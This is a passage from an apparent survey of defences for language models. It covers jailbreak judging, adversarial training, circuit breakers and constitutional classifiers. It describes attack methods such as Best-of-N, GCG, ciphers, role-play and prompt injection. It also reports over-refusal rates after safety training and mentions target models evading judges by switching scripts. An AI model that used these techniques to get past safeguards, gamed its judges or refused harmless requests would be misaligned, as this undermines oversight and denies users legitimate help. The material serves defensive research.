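*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judging against human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, so 78 per cent were false alarms. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The worst affected attack was Best-of-N, which tries each request up to 10,000 times with small random changes of spelling. In one comparison it had the highest attack success rate, but the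 lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Adding a second judge helps less than it would if judges made independent mistakes, because they tend to make the same ones. If the mistakes were independent, two judges with the error rates of the worked example would leave about 90 real successes and four false ones, counting only attacks that both flagged. On a balanced sample of the flagged replies, three judges were right 51 to 59 per cent of the time, but only 17 to 30 per cent of the time on replies that the other judges had all got wrong. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong.

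The title's claim that judges do little better than a coin flip is based on human labels for only those replies that a judge had already flagged. The sample therefore left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The result shows how badly additional judges correct a first judge's false alarms, and it probably understates how well judges do on ordinary replies.

### Yes-or-no judges and rubrics

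A yes-or-no judge decides whether the target complied. Suppose the tutor agrees to write the play, but the teacher in it gives a wrong answer, or the play ends before she reaches question 7. A judge that looks mainly for refusals will count either result as a successful attack. A rubric would give points for what the pupil can use, such as the correct answer and the working.

StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark with its own judge, scores replies from 0 to 1. According to Hossain and colleagues, StrongREJECT found that yes-or-no measures inflated success rates and proposed rating the information in the reply instead. OpenAI's jailbreak rubric takes a similar approach.

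A judge that uses a rubric still makes errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a version of StrongREJECT's judge, counted any score above 0.5 as harmful, and found that 78 per cent of the judge's flags were false. The human standard was lenient. It counted partial compliance as harm and could include instructions that would fail in practice, so a stricter standard would have left even fewer real successes.

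Whether to score the accuracy of a model's answer depends on what the score is for. To estimate danger, a developer needs to know whether the answer would work, which may take an expert to decide. For training a model to refuse, its willingness to help may matter more, because a model that gives wrong instructions today may give correct ones after its next upgrade. Some models also produce false answers that only sound harmful, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research in which these fooled safety judges. A rubric that checked accuracy would treat these false answers as safe and reward the model for giving them.

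OPTIMUS, the graded score that Hossain and colleagues propose, rates the attack, not the model's reply. It combines the attack's similarity to the seed request with a classifier's estimate of how harmful the attack looks. Attacks score highest when both are moderately high, with similarity at about 0.57 and estimated harmfulness at about 0.43, because near-copies of the request are easy to detect and harmless-looking texts may have lost its purpose. The score could help a developer sort candidates before testing them on a model, but it cannot show whether an attack worked.

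### How much capability survives a jailbreak

A model that complies with a jailbreak may still give a worse answer if it also has to decode a cipher or play a role. Researchers call this loss in quality the jailbreak tax. If the loss were large, many attacks that a yes-or-no judge counted as successes would do little harm.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much accuracy five of Anthropic's Claude models lost when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to multiple-choice questions from five scientific benchmarks. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7 per cent with maximum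 reasoning. Much of the difference came from decoding, since Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

The loss of accuracy also depended on the task. It averaged 21.8 per cent across the models on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on one that mainly tested knowledge of biology. Jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced accuracy more. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40 per cent, so performance on long tasks may still drop considerably.

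Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a frontier model much less capable. The evidence is indirect, because answering a multiple-choice question is easier than writing a complete and correct procedure, and an impaired model can still guess the right answer. But it suggests the gap between complying with a request and giving useful help is shrinking as models improve, at least for questions with short answers.

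### Failures shared by a model and its reward model

Shared mistakes can also affect a model's ordinary training. Developers often train models with a reward model, which learns to score replies from human preferences. If the reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, training makes that reply more likely.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, searched for weaknesses in both models at once. An attacker model builds each attack from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and also writes a harmful and a safe answer to it. The reward model scores the two prepared answers, while a separate judge rates the target model's own reply. The method distinguishes three kinds of failure:

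- The reward model scores harmful content highly, but the target does not produce it.
- The target gives a harmful reply, and the reward model scores it low. Further training can correct this.
- The target gives a harmful reply and the reward model scores it highly, so further training would reinforce the harm.

Liang and colleagues first repair the reward model using the cases that fooled it, then use it to train the target on the attacks that drew harmful replies. Both stages include ordinary tasks and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On HarmBench, the share of safe replies from a target with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 75 to 95 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose from 7 to 10 per cent. When the researchers trained the target without repairing the reward model, the share of safe replies reached 86 per cent. That version used 3,000 attacks instead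 of 4,000, so the repair may not account for the whole difference.

A second search, on the repaired system, found failures in 4.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 63.5 per cent before. When failures are this rare, the judge's false alarms matter more. Three researchers had checked 100 of its verdicts from the first search, agreeing with all the "safe" ones and 96 per cent of the "unsafe" ones. If about 64 of those verdicts were "unsafe", matching the failure rate in that search, the judge wrongly flagged two or three of about 39 safe replies. That false positive rate, 6 or 7 per cent, would be enough to produce all the remaining failures. The estimate is very rough, and the repaired model may refuse more plainly, which would make its replies easier to classify. Liang and colleagues describe the remaining cases as nuanced and ambiguous, so people may also find them hard to judge.

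## Training the model on generated attacks

To train the target model on an attack that has passed the checks, the developer needs a loss or reward that defines a better response. The main training methods differ in what the developer has to prepare: a correct reply to each attack, a pair of replies, a way of scoring replies, or samples of the harmful output.

### Examples of the right reply

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs each attack *x* with a right reply *y* and minimises

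$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reply's token number *t* and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for the tokens before it. Each training step makes that reply slightly more probable after that attack. For the homework tutor, *x* could be the play about question 7 and *y* an offer to work through the question with the pupil. WildJailbreak consists of data of this kind.

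StruQ applies the same method to prompt injection. It puts the user's instruction and the outside data in separate parts of the prompt, divided by reserved markers, and a filter deletes any copies of those markers from the data. It fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the right reply ignores it. This imitates the parameterised queries that protect databases, but here the separation depends on what the model has learned, and stronger attacks later got round it.

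Writing right replies by hand is too slow for thousands of attacks. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, took them from the target model itself. Their attacker and target both started as LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, and they wrote about 2,400 seed prompts by hand. Each round had four steps:

1. The attacker model read an earlier attack and wrote similar ones.
2. The target replied. One reward model scored each reply for safety and another for helpfulness.
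3. Attacks that drew unsafe replies became training examples for the attacker model.
4. Replies that scored well on both measures became training examples for the target, together with the attacks they answered.

As a result of step 4, the target trains mostly on attacks it has already resisted, because a successful attack leaves no good reply to imitate. In the first round, Ge and colleagues got more good replies by adding a safety instruction to the prompt. In the last round, they sampled several replies to each attack and kept one that passed. The helpfulness score excluded curt refusals, such as one that scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness.

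After four rounds, the share of unsafe replies to a set of handwritten test prompts had fallen from 31.4 to 4.8 per cent according to the safety reward model, and from 17.2 to 8.0 per cent according to human raters. The human figures are the better guide because the reward model had also selected the training data, so the target model had probably learned in part to write replies that the reward model scores as safe. Ge and colleagues stopped there because only about 10 per cent of the new attacks still worked, which was too few for another round.

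### Pairs of better and worse replies

Preference training shows the model a wrong reply as well as a right one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here *y*<sup>+</sup> is the right reply, *y*<sup>−</sup> is the wrong one, π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right reply becomes more probable relative to the wrong one, so it can fall even when the right reply becomes less probable, provided the wrong reply's probability drops further.

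Prompt injection suits this method because a program can produce both replies without a judge. In the bread recipe example, *x* is the user's request together with the page containing the injected line, *y*<sup>+</sup> is a reply to the user's request, and *y*<sup>−</sup> is a reply to the injected line. Meta SecAlign was trained on such pairs, but the search algorithms from *Claudini* later broke its defense.

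AdvGame uses preference training for both attacker and defender because its creators had found GRPO unstable there, as Bullwinkel and colleagues report.

### Rewards for resisting and finishing the task

In reinforcement learning, the target model responds to the same attack several times, a judge or program scores the responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This requires no prepared reply. The GRPO formula given earlier for the attacker also applies to the target.

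Suppose the assistant is asked to summarize the injected recipe page eight times. It writes three good summaries that leave out the praise for the flour and four that include it, and it refuses to read the page once. If a good summary without the praise earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the three successes each get a training weight of about 1.3. The refusal and the four summaries with the praise each get about −0.8, so training discourages refusing as much as obeying the injection.

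Like the attacker, the model learns nothing when all eight rewards are identical. The developer therefore needs attacks that sometimes work and has to replace them as the model improves.

A target model can exploit a flawed judge just as an attacker model can. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the target model's reward to zero if more than 30 per cent of the letters in its reply to an English request came from non-Latin scripts, because it could otherwise have evaded the judge by switching languages.

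### Fixed collections and fresh attacks

A developer can collect attacks once and train on that fixed set, or generate new ones during training. A fixed set takes fewer resources, and people can inspect it before training starts, but its attacks become less effective as the model's weights change. MART generated new attacks each round.

R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, renews some of them at every update. It comes from *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. The obstacle was the cost of GCG, the gradient search for suffixes, which took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 avoids a full search for each update. It keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks and repeats these steps:

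1. It draws eight attacks from the pool.
2. It improves each of them with five GCG steps against the model's current weights.
3. It updates the model with a sum of three losses. The first makes the agreeing reply that GCG aims for less probable, the second makes a fixed refusal more probable, and the third trains on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usefulness.

The improved attacks stay in the pool, so a later draw can continue where the last one stopped. Every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. The 500 updates used 20,000 GCG steps in total, enough for only 40 standard attacks of 500 steps each.

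GCG then succeeded against the trained model on 5.9 per cent of requests, compared with 31.8 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The protection was much weaker against attacks written in ordinary prose, such as PAIR's. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared the R2D2 model with a similar model that had only ordinary refusal training. GCG's success rate was 7.8 per cent on the R2D2 model and 88.7 per cent on the other, while PAIR's was 59.9 and 69.5 per cent. Mądry and colleagues had found similarly narrow protection when they trained image classifiers on a one-step attack. Generating new attacks during training keeps them suited to the model's current weights, but if they all come from one algorithm, the model may learn to resist little else.

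### Training on internal activations

Developers can also train on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes and generates text. Zou and colleagues do this with a method they call circuit breaking. They reason that countless attacks lead to a much smaller range of harmful outputs, so a developer who trains on the outputs does not have to list the attacks.

Their method uses a set of harmful texts and a "retain set" of ordinary conversations. For a harmful text *x*<sub>*s*</sub> and an ordinary one *x*<sub>*r*</sub>, the losses are

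$$L_s=\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),\,h_\theta(x_s))\big),\qquad L_r=\lVert h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\rVert_2,$$

where *h*<sub>0</sub> gives the original model's activations and *h*<sub>θ</sub> those of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Minimising *L*<sub>*s*</sub> therefore turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, while minimising *L*<sub>*r*</sub> keeps the others where they were. Training begins with all the weight on *L*<sub>*s*</sub> and ends with equal weight on both. If a pupil's play then got the tutor to start reading out the answer key, the change in its activations should make the text break down or turn into a refusal.

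A harmful request is unlikely to produce harmful activations in a model that already refuses well. So for such models, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the training data and kept only the harmful answers.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on plain requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which had been used in training. Circuit breakers cut the average success rate from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent, compared with 31.7 per cent for R2D2. PAIR still succeeded on 23.3 per cent of requests. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reached 100 per cent with a modified attack on the model's input embeddings, which requires white-box access.

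Zou and colleagues designed the method for content that a model should never produce, which makes it harder to apply to prompt injection. An injected instruction could make a model praise a brand of flour, which is harmless text, or make an email assistant send a message, which it has to be able to do for its user.

Latent adversarial training works on activations too, but it keeps the attacker. In Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the attacker changes the activations instead of the text. Take a harmful request *x*, a harmful reply *ỹ* and a refusal *y*. If *f* stands for the layers before the change and *g* for those after it, each step solves

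$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

and then updates θ to reduce

$$L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big).$$

The first line finds the small change that makes the harmful reply most probable, and the second trains the model to refuse despite that change. Sheshadri and colleagues applied such changes at four layers at once.

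This removes the main difficulty of adversarial training on text. Activations are continuous, so projected gradient descent works on them as it does on pixels, and the permitted set is again a small region around the original. The search is also much cheaper than GCG. Combined with refusal training and a similar attack on the input embeddings, the method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure with a Llama 2 model, using less than a 700th of the passes through the network. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7 to 0.9 per cent and PAIR's from 8.9 to 3.3 per cent. (The researchers suspect that their judge produced many false positives, so the true rates may be lower.)

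However, nobody knows which texts correspond to the permitted changes in activations. A new way of disguising a request may shift the activations much further than ε, and training then gives no assurance that the model will resist it.

### Google's training of Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind combined supervised examples with reinforcement learning for Gemini 2.5. The injections try to make an assistant send a user's private data to the attacker. The researchers built the training data in three steps:

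1. They generated varied conversations with different tools, user requests and invented private data.
2. They attacked these conversations with three search methods. TAP and another called Actor Critic write natural language, while Beam Search assembles random tokens. A fourth method used the results as starting points for thousands more injections.
3. For each successful injection, they had the model respond again with a warning in its prompt. A classifier kept only the responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection.

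In MART, some attacks have no good reply. Step 3 solves this problem, and the replies stay close to the model's usual style. The reinforcement learning did not need this step.

The training data included attacks through an email tool but none through a calendar tool. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Gemini 2.0, which did not have this training, and then for Gemini 2.5. The researchers ran the searches against each model.

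| Tool | TAP | Actor Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Email, in training | 99.8 → 53.6 | 66.2 → 40.8 | 74.8 → 4.2 |
| Calendar, held out | 100 → 94.6 | 96.8 → 59.6 | 98.6 → 0 |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47 per cent, but the table shows that this is in percentage points, since the average attack success rate fell from 89.4 to 42.1 per cent. The average fall was almost the same for both tools, so some of the protection carried over to the new one. On the calendar, however, most of the fall was in Beam Search's success rate, and TAP still succeeded nearly every time.

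The model looked much more robust against a fixed collection of attacks. The researchers also replayed 1,799 prompts with injections they had developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92 to 18 per cent. They say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had relied on this test alone.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable overall. Shi and colleagues think this greater capability partly offset the gains against natural-language attacks, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better.

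Prompting was more effective than training in one case, TAP's attacks on the calendar tool. These succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning in its prompt. Against Gemini 2.5, they succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time without the warning and 6.2 per cent with it. The warning may work less well elsewhere, as the researchers suspect that it suits their simple scenarios, in which one extra function call completes the attack. They also acknowledge that they trained and tested with the same attack algorithms and cannot quantify the protection against others.

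### GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. After GPT-Red finished its self-play, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections, which were included in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning alongside ordinary tasks and other safety tasks. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its paper and announcement differ on which).

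OpenAI ran each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks against a defender several times and measured how often it worked. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each area of use, such as web search and function calling, and all of agentic coding, in which the model works on software with files and other tools.

OpenAI reports these results for GPT-5.6:

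| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of attacks, held-out datasets, agentic coding | GPT-Red, apparently in all three | Resisted more than 50 and up to 89 per cent |
| Competition scenarios, new attacks on each model | GPT-Red, with its query tool | Fewer than 4 per cent of attempts succeeded |
| Competition scenarios, existing attacks | People | No real success |
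| Fake chain of thought | An attacker model specialised in this technique | Resisted 95.9 per cent (GPT-5.1: 5.2 per cent) |
| Four other sets of direct injections | Mostly OpenAI's trained attacker models | More robust than GPT-5.1 |
| Tensor Trust | Players of an online game | More robust than GPT-5.1 |

The first row covers the hardest fixed attacks. On the worst of these tests, nearly half of the attacks may still have worked. OpenAI notes that some of its tests contain mislabelled or ambiguous cases, so no model could score 100 per cent on all of them.

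These tests show that the training carried over from weaker attacks to stronger ones and from familiar tasks to new ones. They provide much less evidence about new attackers, because GPT-Red or a related model wrote most of the attacks in both training and testing. GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks that another attacker's would not share, as the R2D2 model apparently did with GCG. Sorting attacks by strength can also leave near-duplicates in different halves, such as a weak and a strong version of the same attack.

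The competition test with new attacks is more demanding, because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its drafts. OpenAI ran it without the additional safeguards used in its products, so real attackers would probably succeed less often. The 4 per cent is a share of attempts, while GPT-Red's 84 per cent against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the two can't be compared directly. However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI expects each more robust model to help it train a stronger attacker, which would probably find more weaknesses in GPT-5.6.

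The human attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but they are a static set that people wrote against earlier models. They were also an easier test, since people had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in only 13 per cent of the scenarios. The automatic grader counted one success, but this was a mistake. Tensor Trust, in which players try to get past a password check, is also static. None of the tests in the paper had people or an unrelated attacker model develop new attacks against GPT-5.6.

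The result on fake chains of thought shows that training can thoroughly suppress a technique once the developer has found it. GPT-5.1 was trained to prioritize system messages over users, but not on attacks from self-play. GPT-5.6 differs from it in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the 91-point gain. The results concern prompt injection, and OpenAI gives no corresponding figures for jailbreaks.

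### Over-refusal and loss of capability

The WildJailbreak experiments showed that a model trained on disguises only in harmful requests learns to refuse the disguise itself, and that harmless lookalikes in the training data largely prevent this. Training against prompt injection carries a similar risk. A user might ask an assistant to adapt a bread recipe by following the notes on its page. Those notes are instructions in outside data, so a model that had learned to ignore all such instructions could not do the task. Harmless lookalikes for this training would be pages with instructions that the user wants the assistant to follow.

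Zou and colleagues included XSTest in their retain set, so they measured over-refusal with requests from WildChat instead. Refusals rose from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent on Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent on Llama 3. An increase of four points can matter a good deal because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and the WildChat sample represented the rest, the trained Llama 3 model would stop about 340 more attacks per million requests, based on average attack success rates, and refuse about 40,000 more harmless requests.

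Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful requests. The original Llama 2 refused 2.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Refusals rose to 6.4 per cent after plain refusal training, 6.2 per cent with R2D2 and 3.8 per cent with latent adversarial training. These figures are averages over only three training runs, with standard errors of about two to four points, so they cannot establish which method is best. On Llama 3, latent adversarial training raised refusals only from 0 to 0.2 per cent.

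Among the more recent self-play systems compared earlier, AdvGame's defender lost ground on XSTest, while AdvGRPO's with the smaller attacker did not.

Training can also make a model's answers worse, even if it still answers every harmless request. MART's target model scored 3 to 4 per cent lower for helpfulness after the fourth round than after the first. Latent adversarial training reduced Llama 3's score on a broad knowledge test from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent. Circuit breaking only slightly lowered Mistral's score for conversation on MT-Bench, from 7.60 to 7.53 out of 10.

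It is harder to determine how much R2D2 reduces a model's conversational ability. *HarmBench* reports an MT-Bench score of 6.0 for its R2D2 model and 6.5 for an ordinary Mistral chat model, while Zou and colleagues measured 7.6 for the same chat model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on attacks, because R2D2 started from Mistral's base model and used different conversation data.

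For the large commercial models, the evidence is mainly the developers' assurances. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss from adversarial training and point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1,392 on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, level with other top models. But the ranking doesn't show how Gemini would have scored without the training. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for capability and over-refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected, but its announcement gives no figures.

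## Training separate classifiers on generated attacks

A developer can also leave the target model unchanged and train a separate classifier to screen its inputs and outputs, using the generated attacks as labelled examples of what to block.

### Why use a separate filter

One advantage is that the developer can update the filter without retraining the homework tutor. Training the tutor to resist a new technique may also make it a worse tutor, so the developer has to test all its abilities again. Replacing the filter leaves the tutor's weights unchanged, so the developer only has to test what the new filter blocks.

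A filter can also check the reply, no matter how the pupil disguised the request, because the answer to question 7 is the same in a play, a poem or a radio sketch. Circuit breaking relies on a similar idea but changes the model itself.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned to filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* after finding that training a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

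Filters add computation to every conversation. Like circuit breaking, output filters are also less suited to prompt injections than to jailbreaks, because a prompt injection may produce text that looks harmless.

### From written rules to training data

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They start from a constitution, which here means a list in plain language of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. A constitution for the tutor might forbid finished answers and other pupils' marks, and permit explanations of a method and the date of the exam. The researchers turn the list into training data as follows:

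1. A helpful-only model, which has learned to help but not to refuse, writes questions in every category. It then writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Programs and language models transform these texts. They translate and paraphrase them, vary the system prompt, and apply known jailbreak techniques singly or in combination. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
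3. In automated red teaming, a helpful-only model reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks on the forbidden questions. For a long attack, it first outlines the conversation in stages and then fills in each stage.
4. Language models check whether each attack drew a harmful reply and whether that reply overlaps enough with a direct answer to the original question. The researchers add a similar number of harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects.
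5. The researchers mix in ordinary harmless conversations and train the classifiers on the result.

### Scoring a reply token by token

The input classifier is a language model that receives the whole prompt inside a template describing the task and predicts whether the next words should be "harmful" or "not harmful". It also blocks any attempt to set up a code with the target model, whatever the code is for, because a coded reply could get past the output classifier.

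The output classifier has to work while the reply is still appearing on the user's screen. At every token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T})=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big),$$

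where *t*<sub>1:*T*</sub> is a reply of *T* tokens, and *y* is 1 if the reply as a whole is harmful and 0 if not. The sum adds a penalty for each token, the binary cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. At any point in a harmful reply, an estimate of 0.9 costs about 0.1, while an estimate of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The classifier therefore does best by raising the alarm as early as it can. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. With weight λ, it discourages the classifier from fitting its examples too closely.

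Giving every token the label of the complete reply causes a problem when harmful and harmless replies start the same way. A play in which the teacher reads out the answer key may open exactly like one in which she reads out the exam date. If half the plays with that opening go on to reveal the answer key, the loss pushes the estimate for the opening towards 0.5, although the opening is harmless.

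Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by using the highest estimate so far instead of the current one. This matches the system, which cannot undo a decision to stop a reply. A false alarm early in a harmless reply now adds to the loss at every later token, so the classifier learns to wait until it is confident. But then only the highest-scoring token affects the weights, which can make training unstable, so the researchers started with each token's own estimate and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

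### The prototype

The first system used classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model. The researchers invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find security flaws, and 183 actively participated. Participants knew how the system worked and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure of over 3,000 hours comes from this estimate.

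None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level, so the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. The claim is stronger if the answers must be as detailed as an unguarded model's, since no report contained more than five of those. The researchers also believe that many of the high scores came from fooling the grader with harmless rewordings of the question or very long answers that happened to mention the right terms.

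The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that he was disappointed by the focus on a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. A simple model in the paper explains why the researchers set the bar where they did. It assumes that a weapon takes *N* steps, all of which must succeed, and that a step succeeds 95 per cent of the time with full instructions and 50 per cent with half the detail. The most successful participant got full detail on six questions out of ten. If he or she got half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step is

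$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77.$$

Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the process falls from about 8 per cent to about two in a million. Over five steps, it falls only from 77 to 27 per cent, so Willison's objection is stronger for short tasks. Sharma and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and it assumes that steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake.

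The prototype's biggest weakness was that it refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that strict will stop many attacks simply because it blocks so much traffic, and nobody could have used it in a product.

### The later version

For the second system, the researchers built the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, limited the constitution to chemical weapons and greatly expanded its list of permitted content. They tested the system with generated attacks instead of human attackers, combining techniques to create the attacks much as Doumbouya and colleagues had done. A subset of 5,681 attempts used techniques and transformations absent from training.

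The guarded model blocked over 95 per cent of held-out jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14 per cent. In about 1.2 per cent of attempts, the output classifier cut the reply off only after some harmful information had appeared. The attacks were a static set. The researchers also used their jailbreak dataset to help choose the classifiers' thresholds, but this probably made little difference because there were only two thresholds to set.

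Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the method, notes that the increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers had a larger effect on harmless chemistry conversations, blocking a further 3.4 per cent of them and roughly doubling the model's own refusal rate of 3.6 per cent. They also flagged 26 per cent of the chemistry questions in a very difficult science test. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7 per cent.

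The low refusal rate comes from the successor, which did not go through the prototype's hours of human testing. To partly address this, the researchers applied the newer training method to the prototype's broader subject matter. The resulting version refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic and blocked more of the prompts that participants had written against the prototype, but nobody had written attacks against this version itself.

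### Quantity, variety and quality of the data

Larger classifiers generally caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms, as did classifiers trained on more data or on data with more kinds of transformation.

The permitted half of the constitution was as important as the forbidden half. Adding examples generated from it improved robustness by over 40 per cent, even though the training data already included a pool of ordinary harmless conversations. A classifier trained on few harmless examples gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, so the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, which lets more attacks through. Removing any one group of permitted examples, even one about a subject other than chemistry, made the classifiers worse.

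Many attacks from automated red teaming drew a harmful reply that didn't answer the original question. Training on these made the classifiers worse, so the researchers added the overlap check. Data from automated red teaming improved the prototype, but the researchers left it out of the later version because its harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the boundary less clear. When they did use it, it made up less than 2 per cent of the training set. Most of the variety came from the constitution's categories and from transformations, both of which depend on lists that people wrote.

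The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest that the disguises were new only to the input classifier, because the replies contained a familiar kind of harmful content. Some of the disguises also made the target model write worse, stranger replies, which were easier to spot. The result fits the original argument for checking outputs.

### The public challenge

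From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline universal jailbreak, but had to change it for some questions and supply parts of the answer to the last. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

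The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones. None of these techniques was new, and the training data had covered at least ciphers and role-play in some form, but combining known techniques in the right way was apparently enough to succeed.

The challenge does not show that the public system was weaker than the prototype. If the prototype had yielded one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, there would still have been about a 28 per cent chance of finding none in 4,720 hours of testing.

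Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also kept the classifiers unchanged for the week, while in real use it could update them and watch for accounts that kept triggering them.

### Turning one jailbreak into many

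*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies how to make such updates from very few examples. Suppose the tutor's developer notices that a pupil has obtained answers by role-playing a quiz show whose host gives them away. If the filter were trained on that conversation alone, it might learn to block only that quiz, or anything that mentions a quiz. The developer therefore has a language model write many similar attacks, with other hosts, formats and homework questions, and fine-tunes the filter on them. Peng and colleagues call the first step jailbreak proliferation and the second guard fine-tuning.

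Guard fine-tuning substantially lowered the attack success rate on their benchmark, both for the kinds of attacks observed and for attacks outside that distribution. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. Proliferation was important for getting this wider protection from a few examples.

In this method, unlike most of those described so far, the attacker model only has to vary a technique that a person has already found, which language models do well. But the developer has to notice the first successful attack, and Peng and colleagues list real-time detection among the problems that need more research. An attacker who used a universal jailbreak only a few times might get everything he wanted before the update.

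### Constitutional Classifiers++

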